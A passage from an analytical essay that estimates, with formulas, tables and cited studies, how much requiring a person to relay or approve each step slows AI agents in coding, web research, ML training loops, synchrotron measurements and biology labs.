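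The medians also include time users spent on lunch, sleep and other projects, and they are probably well below the means. Even so, they cast doubt on the assumption that relay latency stays constant as steps get longer. For jobs of up to 135 minutes, the typical wait was about as long as the job or longer, which would keep the latency ratio near or above 1. With a constant ten-minute relay, the ratio would fall below 0.1 for a two-hour job. A laboratory could have shorter waits than the supercomputer users if it knew when each experiment would end and had someone there.

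## Steps that take seconds: searches, file reads and code

Supercomputer users came back soonest after their shortest jobs, but still typically took four to nine minutes. A coding agent usually reads a file or runs a command in less than a second, so a human relay slows down work made of such short steps more than any other kind.

### How long a coding agent's steps take

Zhu and colleagues collected logs from Claude Code and Codex that include timings for both the software and the developers. When a developer makes a request, the model reads the conversation so far and calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. It then reads the result and calls another tool, repeating this until it gives its final answer. The median tool call takes 0.3 seconds and the median stretch of model output takes 5.7 seconds, so a typical step lasts roughly six seconds, and the model accounts for nearly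 all of that time.

The means are much higher, at 18.4 seconds for a tool call and 13.2 seconds for the model, because even coding includes some slow steps. The 4% of tool calls that last more than a minute account for 85% of the total tool time. In Codex, about three quarters of the tool time goes to a single tool, which the agent uses to wait for a running command or interrupt it. In Claude Code, some slow calls are waits for a person, because the log counts a question to the user as a tool call. The mean tool call time therefore somewhat overstates how long the software takes.

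Suppose relaying each step through a person adds 1.4 minutes, the developers' median wait between requests. A six-second step then takes 15 times as long. A 3.6-minute tool call, longer than about 99% of calls, takes only 1.4 times as long. The ratios differ this much even though both steps are the same kind of work and may well belong to the same request.

### Relaying every tool result

The average request takes 4.3 minutes, during which the model receives tool results 7.8 times. If a person had to relay each step and added h minutes each time, the request would take 4.3 + 7.8h minutes.

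| Relay latency | Time for an average request | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 minutes | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 minutes (median wait) | 15 minutes | 3.5 times |
| 7.4 minutes (mean wait, counting no wait as more than an hour) | 62 minutes | 14 times |
| 46.7 minutes (mean wait) | 6 hours 9 minutes | 86 times |

A dedicated relay should do much better than 86 times, because the mean wait includes nights and other work between requests. Within a request, results come back seconds or minutes apart, so someone who has just relayed one is probably still at the keyboard for the next. The table's estimate of 7.4 minutes comes from the capped session totals in the same logs. It leaves out most nights and weekends but still includes lunches and meetings.

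Someone who does nothing else may manage a latency of ten seconds, but they would have to watch the screen for the whole 5.6 minutes and would have almost no time to read anything. The median step adds about 875 tokens (pieces of words) of new text for the model to read. That is perhaps 650 words of English, although much of the text is code. Nobody can check that much in ten seconds, so a person relaying this fast would mostly be pressing a button.

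The average request is also not typical. The median request has one tool return and takes 38 seconds, so many developers would lose only a minute or two to relaying. But one request in a hundred has about 86 returns or more, and relaying 86 would take two hours at 1.4 minutes each.

People can't easily know in advance which kind of request they have agreed to relay. For *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a small coding agent twice on the same requests, with the same random seed. The number of model calls per request differed by an average of 12.9 between the two runs. If each call led to a 1.4-minute relay, the same bug fix could take 18 minutes longer on one attempt than the other, only because the agent took a different route.

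A human relay slows a fast agent by a larger factor than a slow one. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, timed agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. Tasks in the most demanding of their three coding benchmarks needed an average of 36.9 rounds of model output and tool use, and tasks in the slowest took an average of 95.4 seconds. These are probably the same benchmark, in which case each round took about 2.6 seconds. With a 1.4-minute relay after every round but the last, the task would take 52 minutes, or 33 times as long. This relay is no slower than the one that made the average request 3.5 times as long, but these agents spent much less time on each round, presumably because the benchmark had few slow commands and the model was quick.

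Relaying only the tool calls that last more than a minute would make an average request about 14% longer, because only about 0.4 of its 10.8 calls are that slow. But the slow calls aren't necessarily the ones that most need checking. A command that deletes a folder can finish in a fraction of a second, while a test that runs for ten minutes may change nothing. Slow calls are also hard to predict, because the same tool for running commands can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

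### Searching the web

Agents that research questions online, often called deep-research agents, work in a similar cycle. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main actions. A search returns a list of pages with short extracts, and a visit opens one of those pages and summarizes what is relevant. The agents in the study took the two actions about equally often and spent most of each step on model reasoning. The steps normally run one after another because the model must finish reasoning before it acts, then wait for the result before it can reason further.

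*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) reports both the number of turns and the running time for such an agent. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. With one search or page visit per turn, the agent took an average of 45.7 turns and 25 minutes per question and answered 66% correctly. The last turn gives the answer, so a person would have to relay about 45 steps. If each relay added 1.4 minutes, a question would take 88 minutes, 3.5 times as long. If each added ten minutes, it would take nearly eight hours.

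The slowdown of 3.5 happens to be the same as for the average coding request, because the machine takes about 33 seconds per relay in both cases. Other research agents work faster. According to *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's documentation for a research agent that programmers can build into their own software, a typical query might use about 80 searches, and most tasks should finish within 20 minutes. If a person relayed the 80 searches one at a time, a 20-minute task would take 2 hours and 12 minutes, or 6.6 times as long. If the person also had to relay a page visit for every search, the task would take just over four hours.

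Simple questions need fewer searches. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the instructions to the system's lead agent suggest 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact. For a direct comparison, they suggest two to four additional agents with 10 to 15 calls each. At 1.4 minutes per call, relaying a simple question would take between 4 and 14 minutes, and relaying a comparison would take between 20 and 60 calls and up to 84 minutes. The engineers found their early agents "painfully slow" when these ran one search after another, and that was without anyone in between. Running searches and agents in parallel reduced the time for complex questions by up to 90%. (How far a person could gain in the same way by relaying many searches at once depends on how many of them the AI can choose together.)

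A single relay would noticeably lengthen some short research runs. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing medical guidelines, found that Perplexity's research agent took 192 seconds per task and one from OpenAI took 362 seconds. Models with an ordinary search function took 35 to 114 seconds. One relay of 1.4 minutes would add 44% to the Perplexity agent's run and more than double the shortest run with ordinary search.

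Engineers are still making these agents faster, but this helps much less if a person has to relay each step. Zhong and colleagues propose having faster models guess the next search or page visit, so that it can begin before the main model has finished reasoning. This made their agents up to 3.28 times as fast. With the same speedup, the 25-minute BrowseComp run would take less than eight minutes, but the relayed version would fall only from 88 minutes to 70. The person might even have more work, because they would also have to relay the results of wrong guesses, which the agent then discards.

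Commercial products ask for human approval much less often. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that the user can review and change a research plan before the work starts, then watch its progress and interrupt at any time. Google offers a similar, optional plan review. A single 1.4-minute approval adds only 7% to a 20-minute run.

After a user approves a plan, the agent still chooses searches that the user hasn't seen. Each query sends information out as well as retrieving it, and Google advises caution when an agent has access to both sensitive internal data and the web. Someone who relayed every query could notice a company secret in one of them if they read carefully rather than pressing a button every ten seconds.

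### Steps shorter than human reaction time

All of these calculations assume that nothing important changes while the AI waits. An hour later, a file is usually still there and a search engine returns much the same results. The assumption fails when the task is to control a moving object. A pencil standing on its point and leaning by one degree falls flat in about half a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to what they see, and by then the lean has almost quadrupled. This is why people can balance a broomstick on an open hand but not a pencil. Suppose a machine keeps the pencil upright by correcting its position 100 times a second, and a person then has to relay each correction, which takes a fifth of a second. The slowdown formula gives a figure of 21, but the machine can't balance the pencil 21 times more slowly, because the pencil will fall over. In high-frequency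 trading, similarly, the price may have changed before a person can react. A relay makes tasks like these impossible rather than slow, and a person can at most choose the goal and leave the corrections to the machine.

### What users do when they can stop approving each step

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can choose to let it run without asking. Approving an action is easier than relaying one, because the software still carries it out and returns the result. If people find approving actions too much trouble, they would presumably find relaying them worse.

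Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they choose to stop approving. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. (A turn here is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, with a median length of about 45 seconds.)

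These figures are good evidence that many people stop approving each fast step once they are used to the agent, but not that they do so only to save time. Anthropic points out that new users may not have changed the default settings yet, and that trust in the agent seems to grow with experience. The higher rate of interruptions could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so there may be a selection effect as well. Approving dozens of commands is also tedious, and a person might turn off the requests for that reason even if the agent never had to wait.

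Some more direct evidence suggests that speed and the number of steps matter. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and it attributed about 17% to the agent being slow, no longer responding or doing too much. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. One explanation in the study is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and another is that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Comparing how willing the same users are to approve slow and fast commands by hand would help show how much speed matters.

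More than half of the experienced users' sessions still didn't have full automatic approval. Users who gave it may still have been supervising, since they could watch the agent and interrupt it when something went wrong, which takes far fewer decisions than approving each step. A hundred requests like the average one in the logs from Zhu and colleagues would require about 780 approvals if a person approved every step that led to a tool result, but only about nine interruptions at the experienced users' rate.

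Most tool calls finish before a user can interrupt them. The median call takes 0.3 seconds, so a user who sees a bad command will usually be too late to stop it, but in time to stop the next one. This may be good enough for mistakes that can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the share were the same in coding, a person who relayed only the irreversible actions, at 1.4 minutes each, would add about seven seconds to the average 4.3-minute request. This would require a way to recognize those actions before they run, without relying on how long they take.

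## Steps that take minutes to a day: training runs, simulations and instruments

When a step takes minutes or hours, a person relaying the work adds only a little delay while at the keyboard, but can add more time than the step itself takes if they are asleep. The delay from a human relay therefore depends mostly on how much of the day someone is at the keyboard.

### Five-minute training runs

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a short program that sets a coding agent to work on a small language model overnight. The agent edits the training script, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. The fixed length makes the runs comparable whatever the agent has changed, and it allows about 12 runs an hour,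 or about 100 in a night.

If a person had to start each run and report its score, and this added 84 seconds, the median time coding agents wait for their users, each run would take 6 minutes and 24 seconds. The rate would fall from 12 runs an hour to about 9.4, a loss of 22%.

Over 24 hours the loss is much greater. The agent completes 288 runs by itself, but only 75 with a person who relays results for eight hours. Of the 213 lost runs, 192 are lost because nobody is there for the other 16 hours, and 21 because of the 84-second delays. Relaying every result instantly would raise the total from 75 to 96, while working 16 hours with the same delays would raise it to 150. If the person works eight hours a day and takes weekends off, the agent completes 375 runs a week, compared with 2,016 by itself.

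These figures leave out the time it takes the program to start and the agent to edit the script. If this added a minute per run, the agent would manage ten runs an hour alone and about eight with a prompt relay, a slightly smaller loss of 19%.

Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions" before they start, presumably meaning the agent's requests for approval. At this pace, an agent that stopped to ask a question at 1 a.m. and waited until its user woke at 8 would miss 84 runs.

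### How longer runs fit into a working day

A person who leaves at 5 pm can start one last run before going. A five-minute run leaves the GPU idle for nearly the whole night, while a 16-hour run ends at 9 am, just as the person returns. The figures below are for someone who relays results instantly from 9 to 5 every day and always starts a last run at 5 if the GPU is free.

| Length of a run | Runs per day without a relay | Runs per day with a relay | Slowdown |
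|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 288 | 97 | 3.0 times |
| 1 hour | 24 | 9 | 2.7 times |
| 4 hours | 6 | 3 | 2 times |
| 8 hours | 3 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 12 hours | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1 | None |

The slowdown mostly falls as runs get longer, but 12-hour runs are slowed more than 8-hour ones. An 8-hour run that starts at 9 a.m. ends as the person is leaving, so they can start another before they go. A 12-hour run ends at 9 p.m., and the next can't start until morning. A 24-hour run loses no time on weekdays because it ends at the same time of day it started. With weekends off, the laboratory would complete five of these runs a week rather than seven.

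Simulations often take this long and finish at less convenient times, as did the 21-hour calculations in the catalyst search that Kavalsky and colleagues modeled.

The length of a training run is partly a matter of choice, unlike the length of most chemical reactions. A laboratory with a human relay could keep its five-minute runs for the daytime and test the most promising change in a 16-hour run at night. (It could also queue many short runs before everyone goes home, though the AI would have to choose them all without seeing any of the night's results.)

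### What the training loops found

Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, the changes made training a larger model 11% faster. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One GPU doing five-minute runs one after another can complete only 576 in 48 hours, so some of the 700 must have stopped early or overlapped, unless "two days" is approximate. At 75 runs a day, a relayed agent would have needed more than nine days for 700 runs.

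Before this experiment, people had already cut the training time on the leaderboard of *nanochat*, Karpathy's project for training small language models, from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 2.02 hours on March 4. Most of that gain came from switching to a different training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. An agent in the published version of autoresearch couldn't have made that switch, however many runs it completed, because the rules forbid changing how the data are prepared.

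Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested the loop against older tuning methods. Each method had three attempts with 24 hours of training time per attempt, not counting the language models' own running time. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. All the methods started from about 0.991. An agent that edited the code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 300 runs per attempt and reached an average of 0.9770. A standard statistical algorithm that could adjust only 14 listed settings reached 0.9768. Combining a different algorithm with Opus 4.6 gave the best result, 0.9739.

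Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after 300 runs. An autonomous agent completes that many in about a day, while a relayed agent attended for eight hours a day takes about four days. The relay delays the result by about three days, but neither agent gains much from further runs, so someone who compared the two after a week might find almost no difference.

There were still improvements to find when the gains leveled off. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, gave the language model a statistical model that predicted the score of each proposed change and how uncertain the prediction was. Their system used these predictions to decide which changes to test. Starting from the same point, it improved the score about 2.4 times as much as a loop in which the language model only reflected on its own results.

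Luck also has a large effect on final scores. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a similar system with 20-minute runs. Five attempts with identical inputs ended with scores between 0.964 and 1.020, a spread about as large as the difference between the system's best attempt and a much simpler loop. A prompt human relay would reduce the number of runs by less than 7%, and detecting the effect on the final score would take many repeated attempts.

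The statistical algorithm performed well enough that it could be used to run experiments overnight without giving an AI control of the GPU. An AI that is only allowed to recommend experiments could recommend the algorithm, along with the settings it should adjust and their limits. A person would start it at 5 p.m., and it would choose each run from the results of earlier ones until morning. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, classical algorithms matched a code-editing agent built on a smaller model in about a quarter of the training time. But they can't invent a new design for the network, so this works only when the useful changes are among the settings the AI listed.

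### Expensive experiments at AI companies

Many experiments at AI companies are much larger than these. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply the company's research labor by 900, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate.

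Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One pointed out that experiments were already waiting for computing power. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal pace, far below 900. For example, one expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three.

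An example shows why the estimates are so much lower than 900 and how much a human relay would matter. Suppose an experiment runs for 20 hours and people spend ten hours designing, coding and analyzing it. Doing that ten hours of work 30 times as fast cuts the total from 30 hours to 20 hours and 20 minutes. The whole process is then about 1.5 times as fast, and a one-hour relay would add only 5% to the total. If the experiment runs for 20 minutes instead, the same speedup cuts the total from 10 hours and 20 minutes to 40 minutes. That is over 15 times as fast, but a one-hour relay would then make the total two and a half times as long.

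Long experiments therefore limit both how much fast thinking can achieve and how much a slow relay can hold up the work. The researchers expected the largest gains in small experiments, where coding takes most of the time, and some thought that AI copies would find ways to replace large experiments with small ones. One estimated that this would speed up the experimental work by only 5%, and another estimated a tenfold speedup. If the higher figure is right, a relay would become more of a problem as the AI improved, because more of the AI's steps would be short. However, some techniques work only in large models, so small experiments can't replace all the large ones.

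Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and probably biased sample. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so the researchers were guessing about work they had not yet seen.

### Choosing experiments well

The five researchers disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would speed up the experimental work. Two thought it would do so by 10% to 15%, while two others said at least twofold and perhaps four- or fivefold. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with human experts.

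Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model or human expert working on a problem describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model or expert then designs the next experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

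Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it needed about 17 GPU hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The problems were easy to score and needed only one GPU, so the advantage may be smaller in the largest projects. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient.

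Like Karnofsky's tool, the tested model could recommend experiments but not run them. This seems to have made its choices little worse. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts when it only recommended experiments and 0.80 times as efficient when it also ran them, although the uncertainty is large enough that there could be a moderate difference in either direction. The relay was another AI, and the measure counts only hours when the GPU is busy, so it excludes any delay between experiments.

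A better choice of experiments can make up for such a delay. If an AI needs only 1/m as many experiments as a less capable AI that runs its own, it takes

(n/m)(e + h)

with a human relay, while the less capable AI takes ne. (Here n is the number of experiments the less capable AI needs, e and h are the step duration and relay latency as before, and model time is zero.) The two are equal when

h = (m − 1)e.

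With an m of 2.3, the relayed AI is faster if the person takes less than 1.3 times the length of an experiment. That limit is 6.5 minutes for a five-minute run, 78 minutes for a one-hour run and about 31 hours for a one-day run. The time saved by good choices grows in proportion to the length of the runs, while a ten-minute relay adds ten minutes whatever the length of the run.

This comparison is between two AIs of different ability. An agent and a tool built from the same model would choose equally well, so the agent would still be ahead. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate continued, a laboratory whose relay made the work 1.28 times slower, as in the attended hours of the five-minute loop, would catch up with the agent's present pace in about a month. If the loop were attended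 for only eight hours a day, the work would be 3.84 times slower and catching up would take nearly six months. With day-long runs and a ten-minute relay staffed around the clock, it would take about one day.

An AI may also be able to use the wait. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The extra thinking also made each attempt 53% more expensive.

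The price of an experiment matters as well as its length. *TasteVal* values an hour on one GPU at $2.50 and an hour of an expert's time at $119. A five-minute run on one GPU therefore costs about 21 cents, while 84 seconds of the expert's time costs $2.78, about 13 times as much. A full day on 1,000 GPUs costs $60,000. If an expert spent an hour reviewing the plan while the GPUs sat idle, the review would cost about $2,600 and would pay for itself if it prevented one wasted run in 23. A company with other experiments waiting would run those during the review, so the review would cost less.

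An expert may not be able to improve the plans of a model that chooses experiments better than experts do. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, a weakness that a reviewer might catch. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

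### Scarce time on X-ray instruments

A company can usually rent more GPUs, but more time at a synchrotron, a large accelerator that produces intense X-rays, is much harder to get. Research groups typically receive a few days of "beamtime" for their measurements. Corrao, Maffettone and colleagues connected AI programs to two instruments at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York (*A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments*, 2025). One uses X-ray diffraction, which shows how the atoms in a material are arranged over long distances, and takes about ten seconds per point. The other uses X-ray absorption to examine the immediate surroundings of one element's atoms, and takes about ten minutes.

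In three days of beamtime, the diffraction instrument could measure 25,920 points by itself, or about 2,760 if a person added 84 seconds to each. The absorption instrument could measure 432 points by itself, or 379 with the same delay if people took turns around the clock. If someone was there for only eight hours a day, it would measure fewer than 130. The group couldn't make up for the lost nights the following week because the next group would have the instrument.

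These instruments can keep running without an AI by following a fixed grid of points, but an AI can skip the uninformative points. Measuring all of the roughly 17,000 points on a wafer 60 millimeters across would take about two days by diffraction and about four months by absorption. Corrao and colleagues cite earlier work on mapping strain in materials with neutrons, in which an AI that chose its own measurements needed only 30% to 40% of the full data.

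If 35% were also enough for the wafer, an autonomous AI would finish the diffraction map in about 17 hours. With an 84-second relay it would take six and a half days, over three times as long as measuring every point on the grid, because the waiting would take much longer than the time saved by choosing good points. The absorption map would take the AI 42 days without the relay and 48 with it, both far less than the four months needed to measure every point. Having a person relay every choice would therefore be reasonable on the slower instrument, but on the faster one it would be better to measure every point without the AI.

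Corrao and colleagues let their AI programs request measurements without a person handling each one. The requests go to an intermediary program, the "adjudicator", which researchers control and which passes on only permitted measurements. The researchers can watch the results live, add measurements of their own or switch the AI off, and the AI has no access to the safety interlock system.

Even then, someone may have to change the sample. *Automated end-station at the soft X-ray beamline featuring robotic air-to-ultrahigh-vacuum sample transfer* (2026) describes a robot that does this at a type of instrument where researchers and staff normally have to stay to change samples and handle routine control. Without such a robot, an AI that can choose every measurement still has to stop when it finishes with a sample at night.

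People can also delay an experiment before the first measurement. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) report three sessions, totaling more than 50 active hours, at another instrument in the same facility. One scientist directed a team of AI agents built on Claude Code, while statistical software chose where to measure next. Setting up a basic autonomous experiment there used to take about six hours, and such experiments usually needed three experts to be available at the same time. Luthra and colleagues estimate that setup would now take one scientist an hour. The five hours saved are about 7% of a three-day allocation of instrument time.

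The scientist made 23 requests to change how the software chose its measurements, for example by giving it a new objective or a different area to search. That is about one every two hours, so even a slow reply would have affected few measurements. The median time from a request to the first measurement under the new instructions was 22 minutes, including 12 minutes after the scientist gave permission to proceed. Similar changes used to take a few hours each.

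Previously, a complicated change might have had to wait months for the group's next beamtime. The slowdown formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that work can resume as soon as the person is ready. In the third session, the agents rewrote the software to follow the orientation of two crystal-like structures at once, and the first measurement came 47 minutes after the request. If the work had taken a few hours longer and the beamtime had run out, the measurement could have come months later.

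## Steps that take days or longer: wet-lab biology and trials

In most biology laboratories, the pace depends on how fast cells grow and reactions finish, rather than on when time on a shared instrument runs out. If an experiment takes days, a person who relays an AI's recommendation within an hour should add little delay. We can check this against two laboratory projects that used OpenAI's GPT-5. In one, people carried out every experiment the model proposed, and in the other, robots did most of the work.

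### A cloning protocol that people carried out

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a protocol for cloning DNA. In this protocol, enzymes join a gene to a circular piece of DNA called a plasmid, and bacteria take up the plasmid and copy it as they multiply. A scientist then spreads the bacteria on growth plates and counts the colonies that appear. More colonies from the same amount of DNA mean a more efficient protocol.

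In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 versions of the joining reaction, for a total of 44. Scientists carried them out, counted the colonies and uploaded the data, and the model saw the best results before it proposed the next set. Each round therefore counts as one step here, even though it contains several reactions. The scientists answered clarifying questions but contributed no ideas.

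OpenAI says an experimental cycle takes one to two days. The standard joining reaction takes only 30 minutes, while colonies usually need a night to grow large enough to count, so growth probably took up most of each cycle. The relay delay is the time that passed before someone noticed the new proposals or uploaded the counts. It excludes pipetting, which would also take a robot time. OpenAI didn't report the delay, but an hour per cycle would add 2% to 4% to the cycle's length, or five hours over the whole series.

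This experiment also fits working hours unusually well. The bacteria need a night to grow, so a scientist who spreads them on plates in the late afternoon loses little time by counting the colonies the next morning. Some of GPT-5's proposals had to wait for a later round because the laboratory didn't have the right reagents, but an AI controlling robots would have had to wait for them too.

The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original. The best joining reaction, which came from the fifth round, improved efficiency 2.6-fold, but most of the gain came from a 36-fold improvement in how the bacteria take up the DNA. The new method was to spin the cells down in a centrifuge and remove half the liquid before adding the DNA. GPT-5 proposed this in a single round of 13 protocols, with no earlier results to learn from. A human relay can delay a single round only once,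 so it would barely have delayed this improvement.

### A protein recipe and a robotic laboratory

In the second project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks aimed to make protein more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the method uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory mixed them in plates with 384 small wells, kept the plates warm and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein was fluorescent, so a brighter well contained more of it. Software then returned the results to GPT-5.

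The project used more than 580 plates and tested over 36,000 recipes. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. People obtained this figure by retesting the best recipes by hand in small tubes, the format used for the earlier record.

Smith, Wong and colleagues confirm in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the six rounds took six months. A round therefore lasted about a month on average, and a one-hour relay in each would have added about 0.1% to its length. The last three rounds took two months in total, or about 20 days each, so the same relay would have added about 0.2%.

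The reactions took up little of that month. They usually stayed in the incubator for 20 hours, about 3% of a month, although each round used 32 to 146 plates, which the robots may have processed in several groups. The paper doesn't break down the rest of the time, but it describes a good deal of human work. In the first round, copies of the same recipe produced very different amounts of protein, so the staff changed several stock solutions to help the robots dispense them accurately. After the second round, they bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third, they switched to a different DNA template and improved their preparation of the bacterial extract, which involves growing, washing, freezing and breaking open the cells. Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded materials during the project, and six others helped monitor the laboratory remotely.

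Most of this work isn't relay latency, because no robot was available to do it sooner. The 0.1% is only the time the project would have gained if someone had also taken an hour to pass on each set of designs. A laboratory that needed no human work might save far more. If machines did everything, had room for all the plates at once and finished a round in 24 hours, six rounds would take six days instead of six months. A one-hour relay per round would then add about 4%, which is 30 times the earlier share but still small.

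The two projects had different goals, so comparing them can't show how much is lost by using a human relay. Ginkgo's 40% lower cost means about 1.65 times as much protein per dollar, a much smaller gain than the cloning project's 79-fold improvement. But the cloning project started from a standard commercial protocol, while Ginkgo was trying to beat a record that specialists had published in August 2025.

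The researchers at Ginkgo also changed the conditions before the fourth round, giving GPT-5 internet access, tools for analyzing data and the record holders' paper. Performance jumped, but the DNA template and bacterial extract had improved at the same time. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, who led the team that held the record, considered the new recipe "broadly similar" to the old one. Measuring the effect of a human relay would require giving the same model the same goal in the same laboratory, with a relay in some attempts and not in others.

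### What the robots added

Robots greatly increased the number of experiments. People tested 57 protocols in the cloning project, while Ginkgo's robots tested at least 1,656 recipes in each of its six rounds. To test new molecules, scientists typically spent many hours in the laboratory mixing hundreds of chemical combinations (Michigan Public, 2026).

A laboratory with thousands of wells can also test each recipe more than once. Red Queen Bio's scientists ran each reaction only once in the first screening, and when they retested the top eight, many did worse. Since the best results of each round shaped the next, a result that was high by chance could misdirect the model in the next round. Ginkgo's robots made four copies of each recipe, and averaging them halves the random error if the errors are independent.

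Robots don't automatically make results repeatable, though. On some of Ginkgo's early plates, results from copies of the same recipe had a standard deviation of more than 40% of their average. The median fell to 17% only after staff changed the stock solutions. Red Queen Bio also had a robot run the standard cloning protocol and one of GPT-5's early improvements to it. The improvement was 2.13-fold with the robot and 2.39-fold with people, so the robot ranked the two protocols correctly, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI compared the quality of the robot's work with that of the scientists but gave no timings, so the trial can't show whether the robot would have shortened a round.

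Robots can also work at night. A person who works from 9 to 5 has to start a 20-hour incubation between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. for it to end during the next working day, while a robot can start one at any hour. But when Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, which delayed the results and may also have changed them. From the fourth round on, the researchers told GPT-5 how long each plate had actually been incubated.

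An AI with a human relay could have had all these benefits. GPT-5 listed the contents of every well in a file for each plate, and software checked that the robots could make the plate. A person could have looked over the files and pressed a button to start each round, six times in six months, and might have caught a mistake. Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for the six rounds, Smith and colleagues found two with fundamental flaws, including one where a unit-conversion error left the wells with only glucose and ribose, so they made no protein.

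### Slow experiments that need quick decisions

The relay can take longer than an hour. If an experiment ends at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody returns until 9 a.m. on Monday, the next one starts 63 hours late.

| Length of a round | Added by a one-hour relay | Added by a wait from Friday evening to Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 263% |
| 2 days | 2% | 131% |
| 20 days | 0.2% | 13% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 9% |

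For the cloning project, one badly timed weekend could add more delay than all five one-hour relays. The average delay per round is smaller, because most rounds don't end on a Friday evening. Under office hours, the average wait is 15.2 hours, which makes a month-long round about 2% longer.

Some samples can wait safely. In the standard cloning protocol, the joining reaction ends with the tube at 4°C, where it can stay until someone needs it. But colonies left in a warm incubator until Monday would keep growing and might merge, making them impossible to count. Someone could come in on Saturday to move the plates to a refrigerator, which takes a few minutes and requires no decision from the AI.

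Other experiments take a day or more but include a decision that can't wait an hour. To make a reference sample for their measurements, Smith and colleagues grew bacteria in a flask and added a chemical that switches on protein production. They had to add it while the bacteria were multiplying rapidly, and they harvested the cells after 24 hours of growth. Under good conditions these bacteria can double in about 20 minutes. If the culture keeps growing at that rate, a delay of h minutes makes it

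2^(h/20)

times as dense as intended. A ten-minute delay makes it 1.4 times as dense, and a one-hour delay makes it 8 times as dense, by which time rapid growth may well be over. An hour is only 4% of the length of this experiment, but three times the doubling time, and the doubling time is what matters for this decision.

A human relay can still work if the AI can specify a rule in advance, such as the density at which to add the chemical. A sensor and a simple program can then apply the rule at the right moment. Ginkgo's larger cultures already had such controls for temperature, oxygen, acidity, glucose and foam. The AI needs a faster connection only if it can't work out beforehand what to do.

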